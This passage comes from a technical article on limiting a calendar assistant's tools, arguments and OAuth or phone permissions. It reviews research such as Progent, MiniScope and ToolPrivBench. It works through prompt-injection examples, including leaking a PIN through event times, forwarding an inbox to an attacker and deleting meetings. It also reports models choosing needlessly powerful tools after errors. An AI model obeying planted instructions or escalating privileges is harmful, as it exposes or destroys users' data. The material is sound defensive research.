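| Notes of a Google task, 8,192 characters | $95^{8192}$ | 53,820 |

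A call under the narrow schema can therefore carry about 548 bits, or 68 bytes, and the daily quota allows about 685 bytes. If the call uses a menu of 16 titles instead of free text, it can carry only about 26 bits. The event ID can hold nearly ten times as much as a free-text title, and few users see it.

A channel with a small capacity can still leak a secret. Suppose a stranger plants text instructing the model to leak the user's four-digit PIN, 4358, through the start time of an event, by numbering the quarter-hours from midnight on 1 January 2027, starting at zero. Number 4358 is 09:30 on Monday 15 February, which looks like an ordinary appointment. A six-digit login code has a million possibilities, too many for the start time alone, but 16 titles, 35,040 start times and six lengths give about 3.4 million combinations.

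The bound holds for any model and any encoding, because it depends only on the number of calls the harness would accept. It is a worst case, since it assumes that the outsider sees the whole call. If the outsider sees only $f(a)$ for each call $a$, the capacity is $\log_2 |f(A_t)|$. A colleague who can see only when the user is busy learns the start, length and recurrence of a private event, which carry at most 22 bits. If nobody else can see the event, the capacity is zero, however long the title. Removing the guest list and fixing which calendar the tool writes to therefore do more to prevent leaks than shortening the title.

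A low bit count doesn't prove that a call is safe, because a single bit can reveal whether someone has a hospital appointment on Thursday. The calculation also leaves out when the model makes the call, the assistant's other tools and its answer to the user. It doesn't cover deception either, because a false appointment can harm the user without leaking anything. The figure of 526 bits assumes plain English characters. Users who write "Zoë" or "歯医者" need a larger character set, and 80 characters drawn from all of Unicode can carry roughly 1,400 bits, some of them in characters that are invisible on screen.

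### Rules that depend on the task

A fixed schema is the same for every request. Inviting Priya to lunch requires a guest field, but that field also accepts an attacker's address. A policy language solves this by letting the harness apply different rules to the same tool at different times.

Such rules also catch well-formed calls that break an organisation's policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined agents on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, including some that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures it observed, the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter model with no added defences and found that 36.8% of the calls that changed data broke the written policy, even on the more lenient reading of a clause about confirmation.

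Google runs a check like this on its own servers. According to Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server*, the server asks the user to approve sensitive actions, such as changing shared calendar events, so a call to `update_event` may need approval for one event and not for another. A user's approval does not override an administrator's block.

### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool when certain conditions on its arguments hold. The conditions can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, measure the length of a list or match text against a pattern. Two rules for a calendar tool could look like this:

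```
forbid create_event
  when { 0 < guests.length }
  fallback: request user inspection

allow create_event
  when { calendar == "personal" and title match "^[^:/@]{1,80}$" }
```

The checker applies the forbidding rules first. If the model adds a guest, the first rule blocks the call and refers it to the user. Without guests, the second rule allows the call if the calendar is right and the title has at most 80 characters and no colon, slash or at sign. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A fallback can also end the session or return an error message explaining the refusal so the model can try something else.

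A company, a developer or a user can write generic policies, which stay fixed. For each task, a language model also writes a specific policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has read any outside text. The checker applies the generic policy first and consults the task's policy only about calls that the generic policy neither allows nor forbids. The model therefore cannot unblock a call that the generic policy forbids. It also cannot restrict a call that the generic policy allows, so if a developer puts a broad rule allowing `create_event` in the generic policy, any narrower rule written for the task has no effect.

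The policy can change as the agent learns more. In the running example in *Progent*, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

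Each update takes two steps. A model first decides whether the last tool call could justify an update, without seeing the result of that call, which an attacker may have written. If it could, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, then compares the two policies. Where $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies the new policy $P'$ automatically only if

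$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If there is none, the update only removes access. Otherwise the update needs approval, which a person or an automatic setting can grant or refuse. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the action space cannot grow without approval. It holds even if a planted instruction fools the model that writes the policy.

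### Progent on benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated bank, Slack and travel accounts and an office account that includes a calendar. Attackers plant instructions in the data that the tools return. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules brought the ASB rate to zero.

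These main tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. They therefore measure how well GPT-4o, which wrote the policies, judged what each task needed. The solver's guarantee mattered little because nothing stopped an expansion. In other settings on AgentDojo, the first policy without updates cut the rate to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest rate of the automatic settings, and a careful person who reviewed the first policy and each expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so that person would have had little to review.

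The benchmark results also support checking arguments in addition to choosing tools. A defence in which a model removed unneeded tools before the task started let through more attacks and completed fewer tasks than one that also checked arguments. It could only remove a tool entirely or allow it with any argument.

The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, some of which already resisted most of the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 6.8% of attacks without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. Three attacks designed to manipulate the policy updates raised the attack success rate only slightly. The team excluded two travel tasks in which an attacker steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because any policy that allows the booking would allow that hotel too.

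### Where argument rules fail

As those hotel tasks suggest, a rule can compare text with a pattern but cannot judge what the text means. In the Slack example, the final policy fixes the recipient but not the message, so it would not stop a planted email from adding a false line to the summary. The title "Dentist cancelled, call 0900 555 0142 to rebook" likewise passes the two calendar rules above. The pattern in those rules also makes simpler mistakes, rejecting "Lunch 12:30" because of the colon and accepting "Details at example.com".

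*From Alignment to Access Control* separates policies with a concrete definition, which ordinary code can enforce, from fuzzy ones, which only a probabilistic method can enforce. "No guests" is concrete, and "no misleading titles" is fuzzy. A model or a person has to judge whether a call follows a fuzzy policy, and a model can be wrong.

Rules about where a value came from avoid part of this problem. The policy language of *ActGov* (2026) covers the source of each argument as well as its value, and can refuse one argument while still permitting the task. A calendar rule could accept a start time from the user's own message and refuse one from a pasted email, without interpreting either. This is easiest for exact values such as dates and addresses, since a title that a model has written after reading both texts has no single source.

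The rules can also be wrong. *NOMOS* points out that hand-written checks move the bottleneck from the model to the person who writes the policy. Models can write policies faster, but *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) cites studies in which they invented entities and attributes. Suppose a model writes a rule about `participants` for a tool whose field is called `guests`. No call will match that rule. If the rule was meant to allow calls, the user will soon notice that nothing works, but if it was meant to forbid them, invitations it should have blocked may go out.

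*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related objection to Progent, that an update based on an attacker's text may loosen the policy. The solver check prevents this only if someone refuses the bad expansions, so a user who approves every prompt loses the guarantee. A vague request such as "sort out my Thursday" can also make the first policy too broad before any attacker is involved.

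Developers can test a policy like any other code. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses a different rule language, cautions that executable rules do not prove that a policy is complete, since one missing exception can still produce a wrong decision. It recommends test scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, and mutation tests, in which a developer deliberately breaks a rule and checks that a test fails.

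## The permissions beneath the tools: phone settings and OAuth scopes

The limits on tools and arguments exist only in the harness's code. The phone or the calendar service has its own permission checks for each request. If a harness sends Google a request to delete an event, Google has no information about which tools the model has. It deletes the event if the credential sent with the request permits deletion.

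An action must therefore pass two checks. Let $S$ be the action space, with each tool call represented by the request that the harness sends for it, and let $G$ be the set of requests that the credential permits. When everything works, the model can cause only the requests in $S \cap G$. If a flaw in the harness lets any request through, or if the model obtains the credential and can send its own requests, the model can cause any request in $G$.

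For the two-tool assistant, $S$ contains one kind of Google Calendar request, to add an event. If the developer asked the user for full calendar access, $G$ also contains requests that clear the primary calendar or share it with an outsider. The narrow catalogue then protects the user only while the harness works as intended.

Harnesses often check less than their developers might assume. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. By default, they control which tools a model can use but do not authorise each call, with its actual arguments, before running it. Surapani and colleagues add that people value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to grant broad credentials at the start, before they know which ones the agent needs.

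### Keeping the token away from the model

OAuth lets a user give an app access to an account without revealing the password. The app sends the user to Google's login page, where the user signs in and approves a list of scopes. Google then issues a temporary access token, a string of characters that the app attaches to every request. Many apps also hold a refresh token, which lasts longer and obtains new access tokens without involving the user.

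Anyone who has an access token can use it. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, a leaked token therefore exposes everything its scopes cover, and the server can't distinguish between actions that the same scope permits. Google would accept a thief's request to delete Thursday's meeting just as it would accept the same request from the app.

The token should therefore stay out of everything the model can read, including the prompt, tool results, error messages and any file or environment variable that a shell tool could read. The harness should attach the token to a request only after checking the call. A stricter design gives the token to a small separate program that accepts only certain requests from the harness. For the two-tool assistant, that program would forward requests to add an event and refuse everything else. An attacker who found a flaw in the harness could then add events but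 not delete any, unless the small program had a flaw too.

An app that uses the phone's own calendar has no such token to protect, because the operating system grants the permission to the app itself. But any code running inside the app shares that permission, so a model that can run code there can use it.

### Apple's three levels of calendar access

Before iOS 17, which Apple released in 2023, an iPhone app could request only full calendar access, which covered every event on every calendar. Apple's *Accessing Calendar using EventKit and EventKitUI* explains the access levels that replaced this arrangement, with a sample app for each. EventKit is Apple's software library for calendar and reminder data.

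| Access | What the app can do | What the app can read |
|---|---|---|
| None | Open Apple's event editor with the details filled in | Nothing, including the user's changes in the editor |
| Write-only | Add events directly, without the user checking each one | One virtual calendar that contains no events |
| Full | Create, view, change and delete events | Every event on all the user's calendars |

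The first sample app books single lessons and needs no permission. It fills in an event and opens Apple's editor, which runs as a separate process with access to all the user's calendars. The user can choose another calendar, correct the time, and tap "Add" or "Cancel". The app can find out which button the user tapped, but not what the user changed.

This arrangement suits `create_event` well. If a prompt injection makes the model call the tool, the call opens a draft on the screen, which the user can cancel. The user has to tap once for each event, and a careless user may still save a false entry.

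An app without calendar access can also send a reservation to the calendar's inbox, where it appears like an invitation that the user can add or ignore. Apple's 2023 developer talk *Discover Calendar and EventKit* limits this method to restaurants, hotels, travel and ticketed events.

The second sample app books repeating lessons and uses write-only access. According to Apple's *Accessing the event store*, such an app can call all of EventKit's calendar functions, but a request for the user's calendars returns a single virtual one, and a search of that calendar returns no events. New events go to a calendar the user has chosen. The app cannot read any events, even those it added.

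With write-only access, the operating system therefore restricts the assistant to creating events. If a developer carelessly adds a `read_events` tool, the model can call it but gets an empty list. Like any create-only assistant, it can't find or remove its own duplicates. Apple recommends this level only for apps that need their own editing screen, add several events at once, or add events without the user's involvement.

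The third sample app displays a month of events and lets the user delete some of them, which requires full access. Apple advises developers to request this only for a core feature, and warns that users will refuse it more often. Developers must also explain in writing why the app requests each level of access. If the explanation is missing, iOS denies the request, an instance of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

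Apple's permission scheme has no read-only option, so an app that only needs to describe the user's schedule must also hold permission to change and delete it. A read-only assistant on an iPhone therefore depends entirely on its harness to prevent changes.

The other gap is that reminders have no write-only level. An app that adds "Call the dentist" to the reminders list needs full access to reminders, which lets it read, change and delete every item. This makes `create_reminder` the more over-privileged of the assistant's two tools, although a reminder has fewer dangerous arguments than an event. A developer could avoid the extra permission by turning each reminder into a short calendar event, but the user would then lose the list of items to tick off.

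### Android

In 2025, Claude's Android app passed draft events to the calendar app using an intent, a message by which one app requests an action from another. Any Android app can do this without calendar permission because the user saves the event.

For direct access, Android has two permissions, `READ_CALENDAR` and `WRITE_CALENDAR`. An app can hold only the first, which gives Android the read-only level that iOS lacks. But the write permission lets an app change and delete events as well as add them. Both permissions belong to the same group, and the prompt asks about access to the calendar in general, so the user can't tell whether the app wants to read, write or both. A developer who wants the operating system to prevent deletion has to use the intent.

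### Google's scopes: none allows only creation

An assistant that works with a Google account needs OAuth scopes, whatever phone it runs on. Google lists 20 scopes for its Calendar API and advises developers to choose the narrowest one that works, partly because users more readily approve limited, clearly described access.

Four of the 20 scopes each allow an app to add an event, according to Google's reference page for the insert method. They are the first four rows of the table, whose descriptions come from Google's *CalendarScopes*. The last two rows are scopes for managing the calendars themselves.

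| Scope | What it covers | Add events | Delete events | Delete calendars | Share calendars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `calendar` | All calendars the user can access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `calendar.events` | Events on all the user's calendars | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `calendar.events.owned` | Events on calendars the user owns | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `calendar.app.created` | Secondary calendars that the app makes, and their events | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
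| `calendar.calendars` | Properties of calendars, and creation of secondary ones | No | No | Yes | No |
| `calendar.acls` | Sharing permissions on calendars the user owns | No | No | No | Yes |

The columns for adding and deleting events are identical because Google accepts the same four scopes for both methods. All four also let the app view and change events, so Google has no equivalent of Apple's write-only access. A developer who wants a create-only assistant has to enforce that limit in the tool or in a separate program that holds the token.

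The choice of scope still affects what a thief can do with a stolen token. According to Google, only `calendar` and `calendar.acls` let an app share a calendar, so a thief with a `calendar.events` token can't add a sharing rule that would keep working after the token expired. The thief could still read every event and delete events one at a time. With a `calendar.events.owned` token, the thief couldn't reach a colleague's calendar that the user can edit.

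The `calendar.app.created` scope comes closest to least privilege for this assistant. It lets the app create a secondary calendar, named "Assistant" for example, and add events there, which the user sees alongside their other events in Google Calendar. If the token leaks, the thief can read, change or delete the assistant's events, or delete the whole secondary calendar, but can't read events on the user's primary calendar, such as a hospital appointment.

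The scope limits which calendars the app can access but not what it can put in an event, so someone who stole the token could still add an event with a stranger on the guest list. The assistant also can't check for conflicts with the user's other appointments. A developer could add the `calendar.freebusy` scope, which Google describes as permission to view the user's availability, but the token would then reveal when the user is busy, though not why.

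### Apps that hold more permission than they use

Developers often request a broad scope where a narrower one would do. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding by Dimova and colleagues that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes. Calendar software has the same problem. *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards*, a help page from the business login provider Okta, lists the full `calendar` scope as the requirement for creating an event, though Google accepts any of the three narrower ones.

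Convenience is one reason apps request more access than they need. Nylas, which sells developers a single interface to several calendar services, requires the full scope from apps that refer to a user's main calendar by the keyword `primary`. A developer who uses the keyword to avoid looking up the calendar's identifier must therefore request permission to delete every calendar.

Companies that hold such permissions tend to point to the limits in their own code. Cronofy, a calendar service, needs the full scope for some operations, including creating calendars. When customers ask about the alarming consent screen, Cronofy tells them it has no code that can delete a calendar. In the terms used above, deletion is in $G$ but not in $S$. This reassurance holds only if nobody steals the token or changes the code.

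Timekit's *why do you need access to delete calendars in a google account* explains that the booking service needs permission to delete calendars its customers created through it. Timekit's server blocks the deletion of any others, but the company acknowledges that it could do more with its access than it lets customers do. With a scope like `calendar.app.created`, Google's server would enforce that restriction instead of Timekit's.

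### Microsoft's calendar permissions

Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 accounts, divides calendar access mainly into three permissions. `Calendars.ReadBasic` lets an app read events without their body text or attachments, `Calendars.Read` adds those, and `Calendars.ReadWrite` lets it create, read, change and delete events. Microsoft has no create-only permission either, so an app that creates events needs `Calendars.ReadWrite`.

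`Calendars.ReadBasic` is useful for an assistant that answers questions about the day's schedule. It hides the body of an invitation from the assistant, where an attacker has the most room for instructions, although the title can still contain a short one. Google's free/busy scopes hide both the title and the body, so the assistant cannot name the next meeting.

Microsoft also distinguishes delegated permissions, which an app uses on behalf of a signed-in user, from application permissions, which work with nobody signed in and can cover every calendar in an organisation. An assistant for one person needs only the delegated kind. A single flaw in a server that holds an application permission could expose a whole company's calendars.

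### MiniScope: computing the smallest set of scopes

Choosing the smallest sufficient set by hand from this many overlapping scopes is tedious, and the right choice changes with each task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice with a system that sits between the agent and the user's accounts. It is designed for a model that may make mistakes or follow an attacker's text. The agent starts with no permissions. For each request, it submits a list of the methods it plans to call, and MiniScope computes which scopes they require and asks the user to approve any new ones.

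MiniScope first arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, using each service's public documentation. If $M(s)$ is the set of methods that scope $s$ authorises, then scope $t$ is above scope $s$ when

$$M(s) \subset M(t)$$

The algorithm places each scope directly beneath the smallest scope that contains it. The 17 Google Calendar scopes that Zhu and colleagues analysed form a single tree of height five, while the scopes of Dropbox, Slack and Zoom form many small, flat groups.

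A scope's name is a poor guide to its place in MiniScope's hierarchy. MiniScope places `calendar.events.owned` above `calendar.events`, despite its narrower-sounding name, because it authorises more methods. But counting methods ignores how many calendars a scope reaches. `calendar.events.owned` allows a few more kinds of action on fewer calendars, so a user who can edit a colleague's calendar might well consider it the safer grant.

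A simple rule would take the narrowest scope for each method in the plan and request them all. Zhu and colleagues found that this can give a needlessly large result when a method has several possible scopes, as 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods did. They therefore use an integer programme, a calculation that finds the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. Let $x_s$ be 1 if the grant includes scope $s$ and 0 otherwise, and let the cost $c_s$ be the number of methods that $s$ authorises. MiniScope solves

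$$\min \sum_s c_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s:\, m \in M(s)} x_s \ge 1 \ \text{ for every method } m \text{ in the plan}$$

The condition requires each method to have at least one chosen scope that authorises it. If the user has already granted some scopes, the solver fixes their values at 1 and searches for the additional scopes that increase the objective least.

### A worked example on Google Calendar

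The table of Google's scopes is small enough to solve by hand. If only its four methods exist, the weight of a scope is the number of times "Yes" appears in its row. `calendar` has a weight of 4, `calendar.app.created` 3, `calendar.events` and `calendar.events.owned` 2 each, and the two management scopes 1 each.

The user asks the agent to add a picnic to the family calendar and share that calendar with Priya. The plan contains two methods, adding an event and sharing a calendar, and these sets of scopes could cover it:

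| Set of scopes | Total cost |
|---|---|
| `calendar` | 4 |
| `calendar.app.created` and `calendar.acls` | 4 |
| `calendar.events` and `calendar.acls` | 3 |
| `calendar.events.owned` and `calendar.acls` | 3 |

Two sets of scopes tie at 3. Counting all 37 methods breaks the tie, because `calendar.events.owned` authorises more methods than `calendar.events` and so ranks worse. MiniScope would request `calendar.events` and `calendar.acls`. Unlike the full scope, these don't let the assistant delete whole calendars, but they do let it delete events, which the user never asked for. Google offers no smaller scope for this task.

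If the user next asks the agent to delete an old secondary calendar, the solver keeps the two existing scopes and adds `calendar.calendars`, at a cost of 1. The solver chose the lowest-cost option at each step, yet the agent can now use all four methods, as it could have with the full scope from the start. MiniScope limits this accumulation by letting permissions expire.

The programme also counts a method twice if two of the chosen scopes authorise it, because it adds up the scopes' costs. Suppose one scope allows methods A, C and D, another allows B, C and D, and a third allows A to E. For a plan that needs A and B, the first two together cost 6 and the third costs 5, so the solver picks the third, even though it allows five methods and the pair allows only four. Zhu and colleagues note that developers can replace the cost model.

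### Session tokens and approvals

When a conversation begins, MiniScope gives the agent a session token and makes a temporary copy of the user's existing permissions for that session. It keeps the user's real credentials in separate storage. The agent attaches the session token to each call, and a checker compares the call with the copied permissions. If they allow it, the checker replaces the session token with the real credential and forwards the call. A model that leaks its session token therefore doesn't expose the credential that Google accepts.

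This separation also prevents the agent from submitting a harmless plan, obtaining the real credential once the user approves the plan, and then using it for something else.

For each new scope, the user can choose "Always allow", "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Don't allow". Session permissions expire when the session ends, and only "Always allow" carries over to later conversations.

Zhu and colleagues give an example of an attack this stops. A user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent requests permission to read Gmail and opens the email, which contains a planted instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. Deletion requires full access to Gmail, so MiniScope asks the user for that permission. The user notices that a reply shouldn't need it and refuses.

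### How well it worked

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with ten real services, including Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook Calendar and Slack. They had a language model write the requests because public records of what people ask agents to do are scarce. For Google Calendar, the model wrote 37 requests that each needed one method and 117 that needed several.

Five language models were compared with the solver. Each received the list of scopes and the plan and had to choose the smallest sufficient set. The three proprietary models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the solver in 70–83% of cases, and the two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 70B, in 20–34%. When the proprietary models were wrong, they usually requested too much. GPT-5's choices allowed 1.03 to 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, depending on the type of task, and Qwen's allowed up to 2.19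 times as many.

The error rate could exceed 40% for services with deep hierarchies, such as Google Calendar, Drive and Gmail, even when a request needed only one method. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Some of their errors may be defensible choices, because the answer counted as correct is the set of scopes that MiniScope's own scoring method ranks best.

The solver was also much faster than a model. On the most complex tasks, which involved several services, an unprotected agent took 4.91 seconds, MiniScope took 5.23 seconds, and an agent that asked GPT-5 to choose the scopes took 20.5 seconds. Across the tests, MiniScope added 1% to 7% to the running time, excluding the time users spend on approvals. Asking a model cost about 6 cents more per request on complex tasks.

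To estimate how often MiniScope would interrupt people, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with four users. One always chose "Always allow", another always chose "Allow once", and a third gave permanent permission only for reading. The fourth was a language model instructed to consider security. Users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the user. The language model had to confirm about a quarter as often as it would under a system that required separate confirmation for each method.

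No real people took part, and Gmail's permissions differ from a calendar's, so the figures are only a rough guide to the burden on users. The evaluation also includes no simulated attacks. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least-privilege systems should measure the share of attacks prevented as well as false refusals, delays and the burden on users. The case for MiniScope's security rests on its design and on users refusing suspicious requests.

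### What ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested

Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to check the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested from real users. They collected each connector's scopes and tools, then computed the smallest set of scopes those tools needed. Six connectors had more access than necessary.

| Connector | Methods allowed | Methods allowed under the smallest grant |
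|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT presented its Google connectors as read-only, but their permissions allowed it to change and delete emails and calendar events. A user who read the description would have expected a flaw to expose the calendar at worst, but a flaw could also have erased its events. Claude's Google Calendar connector, by contrast, requested access to 15 methods and needed all of them.

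These results date from December 2025. Claude's calendar connector has since gained write access, so it must have at least one of the four Google scopes that allow adding events. Users can see what access a connector currently has in their Google account's list of third-party connections.

### Misuse within a granted scope

MiniScope can't stop an agent from misusing a permission that the user has granted. This matters for Google Calendar, where every scope that allows adding an event also allows deleting one. Suppose the user asks for a dentist appointment, approves `calendar.events` for the session, and then pastes in an email with a hidden instruction to delete Thursday's meetings. Deleting them needs no further scope, so MiniScope allows it without a permission prompt. In the Gmail example, the attack failed only because Google puts deletion in a broader scope than reading.

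Zhu and colleagues say MiniScope could check individual methods, and even arguments such as the recipient of a Slack message, but more frequent prompts could wear users down until they approve everything. The two-tool catalogue prevents deletion without prompts because it has no deleting tool.

*Beyond OAuth* traces the problem to the design of scopes, which authorise kinds of action without specifying their arguments. A scope can authorise "add events" but not "add a dentist appointment at 14:00 on Tuesday, with no guests". The paper proposes PAuth, a system that derives the specific operations a task implies and authorises only those. *Beyond OAuth* reports that PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call in tests on AgentDojo and on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Like Progent's policies, PAuth's limits can be too broad if the request is ambiguous or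 the prompt is manipulated, as Surapani and colleagues caution.

### When there is no single smallest grant

Both MiniScope and the principle of least privilege seem to assume that each task has one smallest sufficient set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this assumption on the tables in which Google and Microsoft publish the permissions for each method. Xu defines the footprint of a grant $F$, a set of scopes, as everything it authorises:

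$$A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s)$$

A grant is sufficient for a task if its footprint contains every method the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. Two minimal grants can each allow a method that the other forbids, so that neither footprint contains the other.

This happened in 3.2% of tasks that Xu built from Google's groups of related methods, and in 30–33% of those built from Microsoft Graph's. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer scopes. One example is reading project information in BigQuery, Google's database service. A scope for BigQuery alone authorises 286 methods, many of which change data. A read-only scope for Google's whole cloud platform authorises 565 but allows fewer changes. MiniScope counts methods, which favours the BigQuery scope, but a user who fears damage more than disclosure might prefer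 the read-only one.

Microsoft rates almost every permission in Graph from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't help in choosing between competing minimal grants. In the two main modes of access, 67% and 74% of competing pairs had the same rating. In one pair, both permissions were rated 4, but one reached 355 endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests, and the other reached 11.

These tables show which methods a scope allows but not which calendars it covers, so they miss some differences that matter to users. In the four-method example, `calendar.app.created` allows the same methods as `calendar.events` and `calendar.calendars` together, but it affects only calendars that the app made, while the other two reach the user's own.

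Xu also had six frontier models choose between permission grants for Microsoft Graph tasks. All the grants were sufficient, but only some were minimal. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, much better than the models in the MiniScope tests did, although choosing from a list is easier than composing a request. In 22.1% of decisions, however, another option was at least as safe as the chosen one on all four of Xu's risk measures and safer on at least one. In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models chose the one that allowed the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9% when they also saw how many operations each one allowed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

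## Do models choose the weaker tool when a stronger one is on offer?

Narrowing tools, arguments and scopes takes work, and each cut leaves the assistant able to do less. A developer could skip this work if the model reliably chose the weakest tool that could do the task. Suppose the phone assistant has two tools that can add a dentist appointment. `create_event` can only add one entry, while `manage_calendar` can add, change, share or delete anything on the calendar. If the model always picked `create_event` for this request, and used `manage_calendar` only when a task needed it, offering both would do no harm.

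### What happens when the weaker tool fails

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios around this choice and named the set ToolPrivBench. Each scenario has a user's request and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the request alone. Three tools have ordinary access, and the other three have more, such as an administrator override or direct database access. Two language models checked that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded the scenarios in which a weaker tool wasn't, so a model that picks a stronger tool can't have needed it.

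The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is down for maintenance. A second call to the same tool works, and the stronger tools work on the first call. Each model has five turns. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which a model uses a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models chose a stronger tool over a weaker one in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open models had the highest rates, 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Stronger tools were chosen more often after weaker ones failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 more after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 more after two had.

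Ordinary safety training did not fix the overuse of strong tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model improved a great deal on harm but only slightly on tool choice. A request to add an appointment doesn't look harmful, so a model that has learned to spot harmful requests has no reason to avoid `manage_calendar`.

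### Labels and instructions

The models in those tests had to work out from the descriptions which tools were stronger. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models. In one condition, each tool description ended with a label stating the tool's privilege, such as `[Privilege: administer, cost 9/10]`. In another, the models instead read Yang and colleagues' instruction to use the tool with the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry it or try others at the same level first. A third combined the two. As a control, the team added labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time.

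The privilege labels reduced early use of stronger tools on seven of the eight models. On Qwen3.5-397B the rate halved, from 38.4% to 19.1%. The eighth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, started at 1.5% and had almost no room to improve. The response-time labels did not significantly reduce the rate on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised it from 18.6% to 30.7%. The benefit therefore came from the information about privilege.

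But this measure misses a model that tries each weaker tool once, gets three errors and then uses a stronger tool, although a second call to any weaker tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted every use of a stronger tool, which gave much higher rates. Kimi K2.5's rate rose from 18.0% to 87.3%. The table shows the broader measure, and its last two columns show the share of scenarios that each model completed using only weaker tools. All figures are percentages.

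| Model | Used a stronger tool: no help | With labels | With instruction | With both | Completed safely: no help | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

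Labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a stronger tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels or the instruction tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each and then used the same stronger tool. When it also had the instruction, which tells it to retry, it called the first weaker tool again, and the call worked.

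Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a stronger tool, but it also completed only 19.9% of scenarios without help. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately not used the stronger tools. This is a good way for a calendar assistant to fail, since the user can add the appointment by hand, though a second call would have made that unnecessary.

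These rates would be lower in daily use, because real tools don't fail on every first call. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, the share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool fell from 70.4% to 8.1%. They ran this check on only three small models, but it suggests a simple precaution, which is to have the harness retry after a temporary error before it returns anything to the model.

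A tool's supplier could also steer a model towards `manage_calendar` by falsely labelling it low-cost. When the team replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, the labels kept most of their effect, so models may well follow a wrong label too. The developer, not the supplier, should therefore write the labels.

### Bigger catalogues, permission lists and attacks

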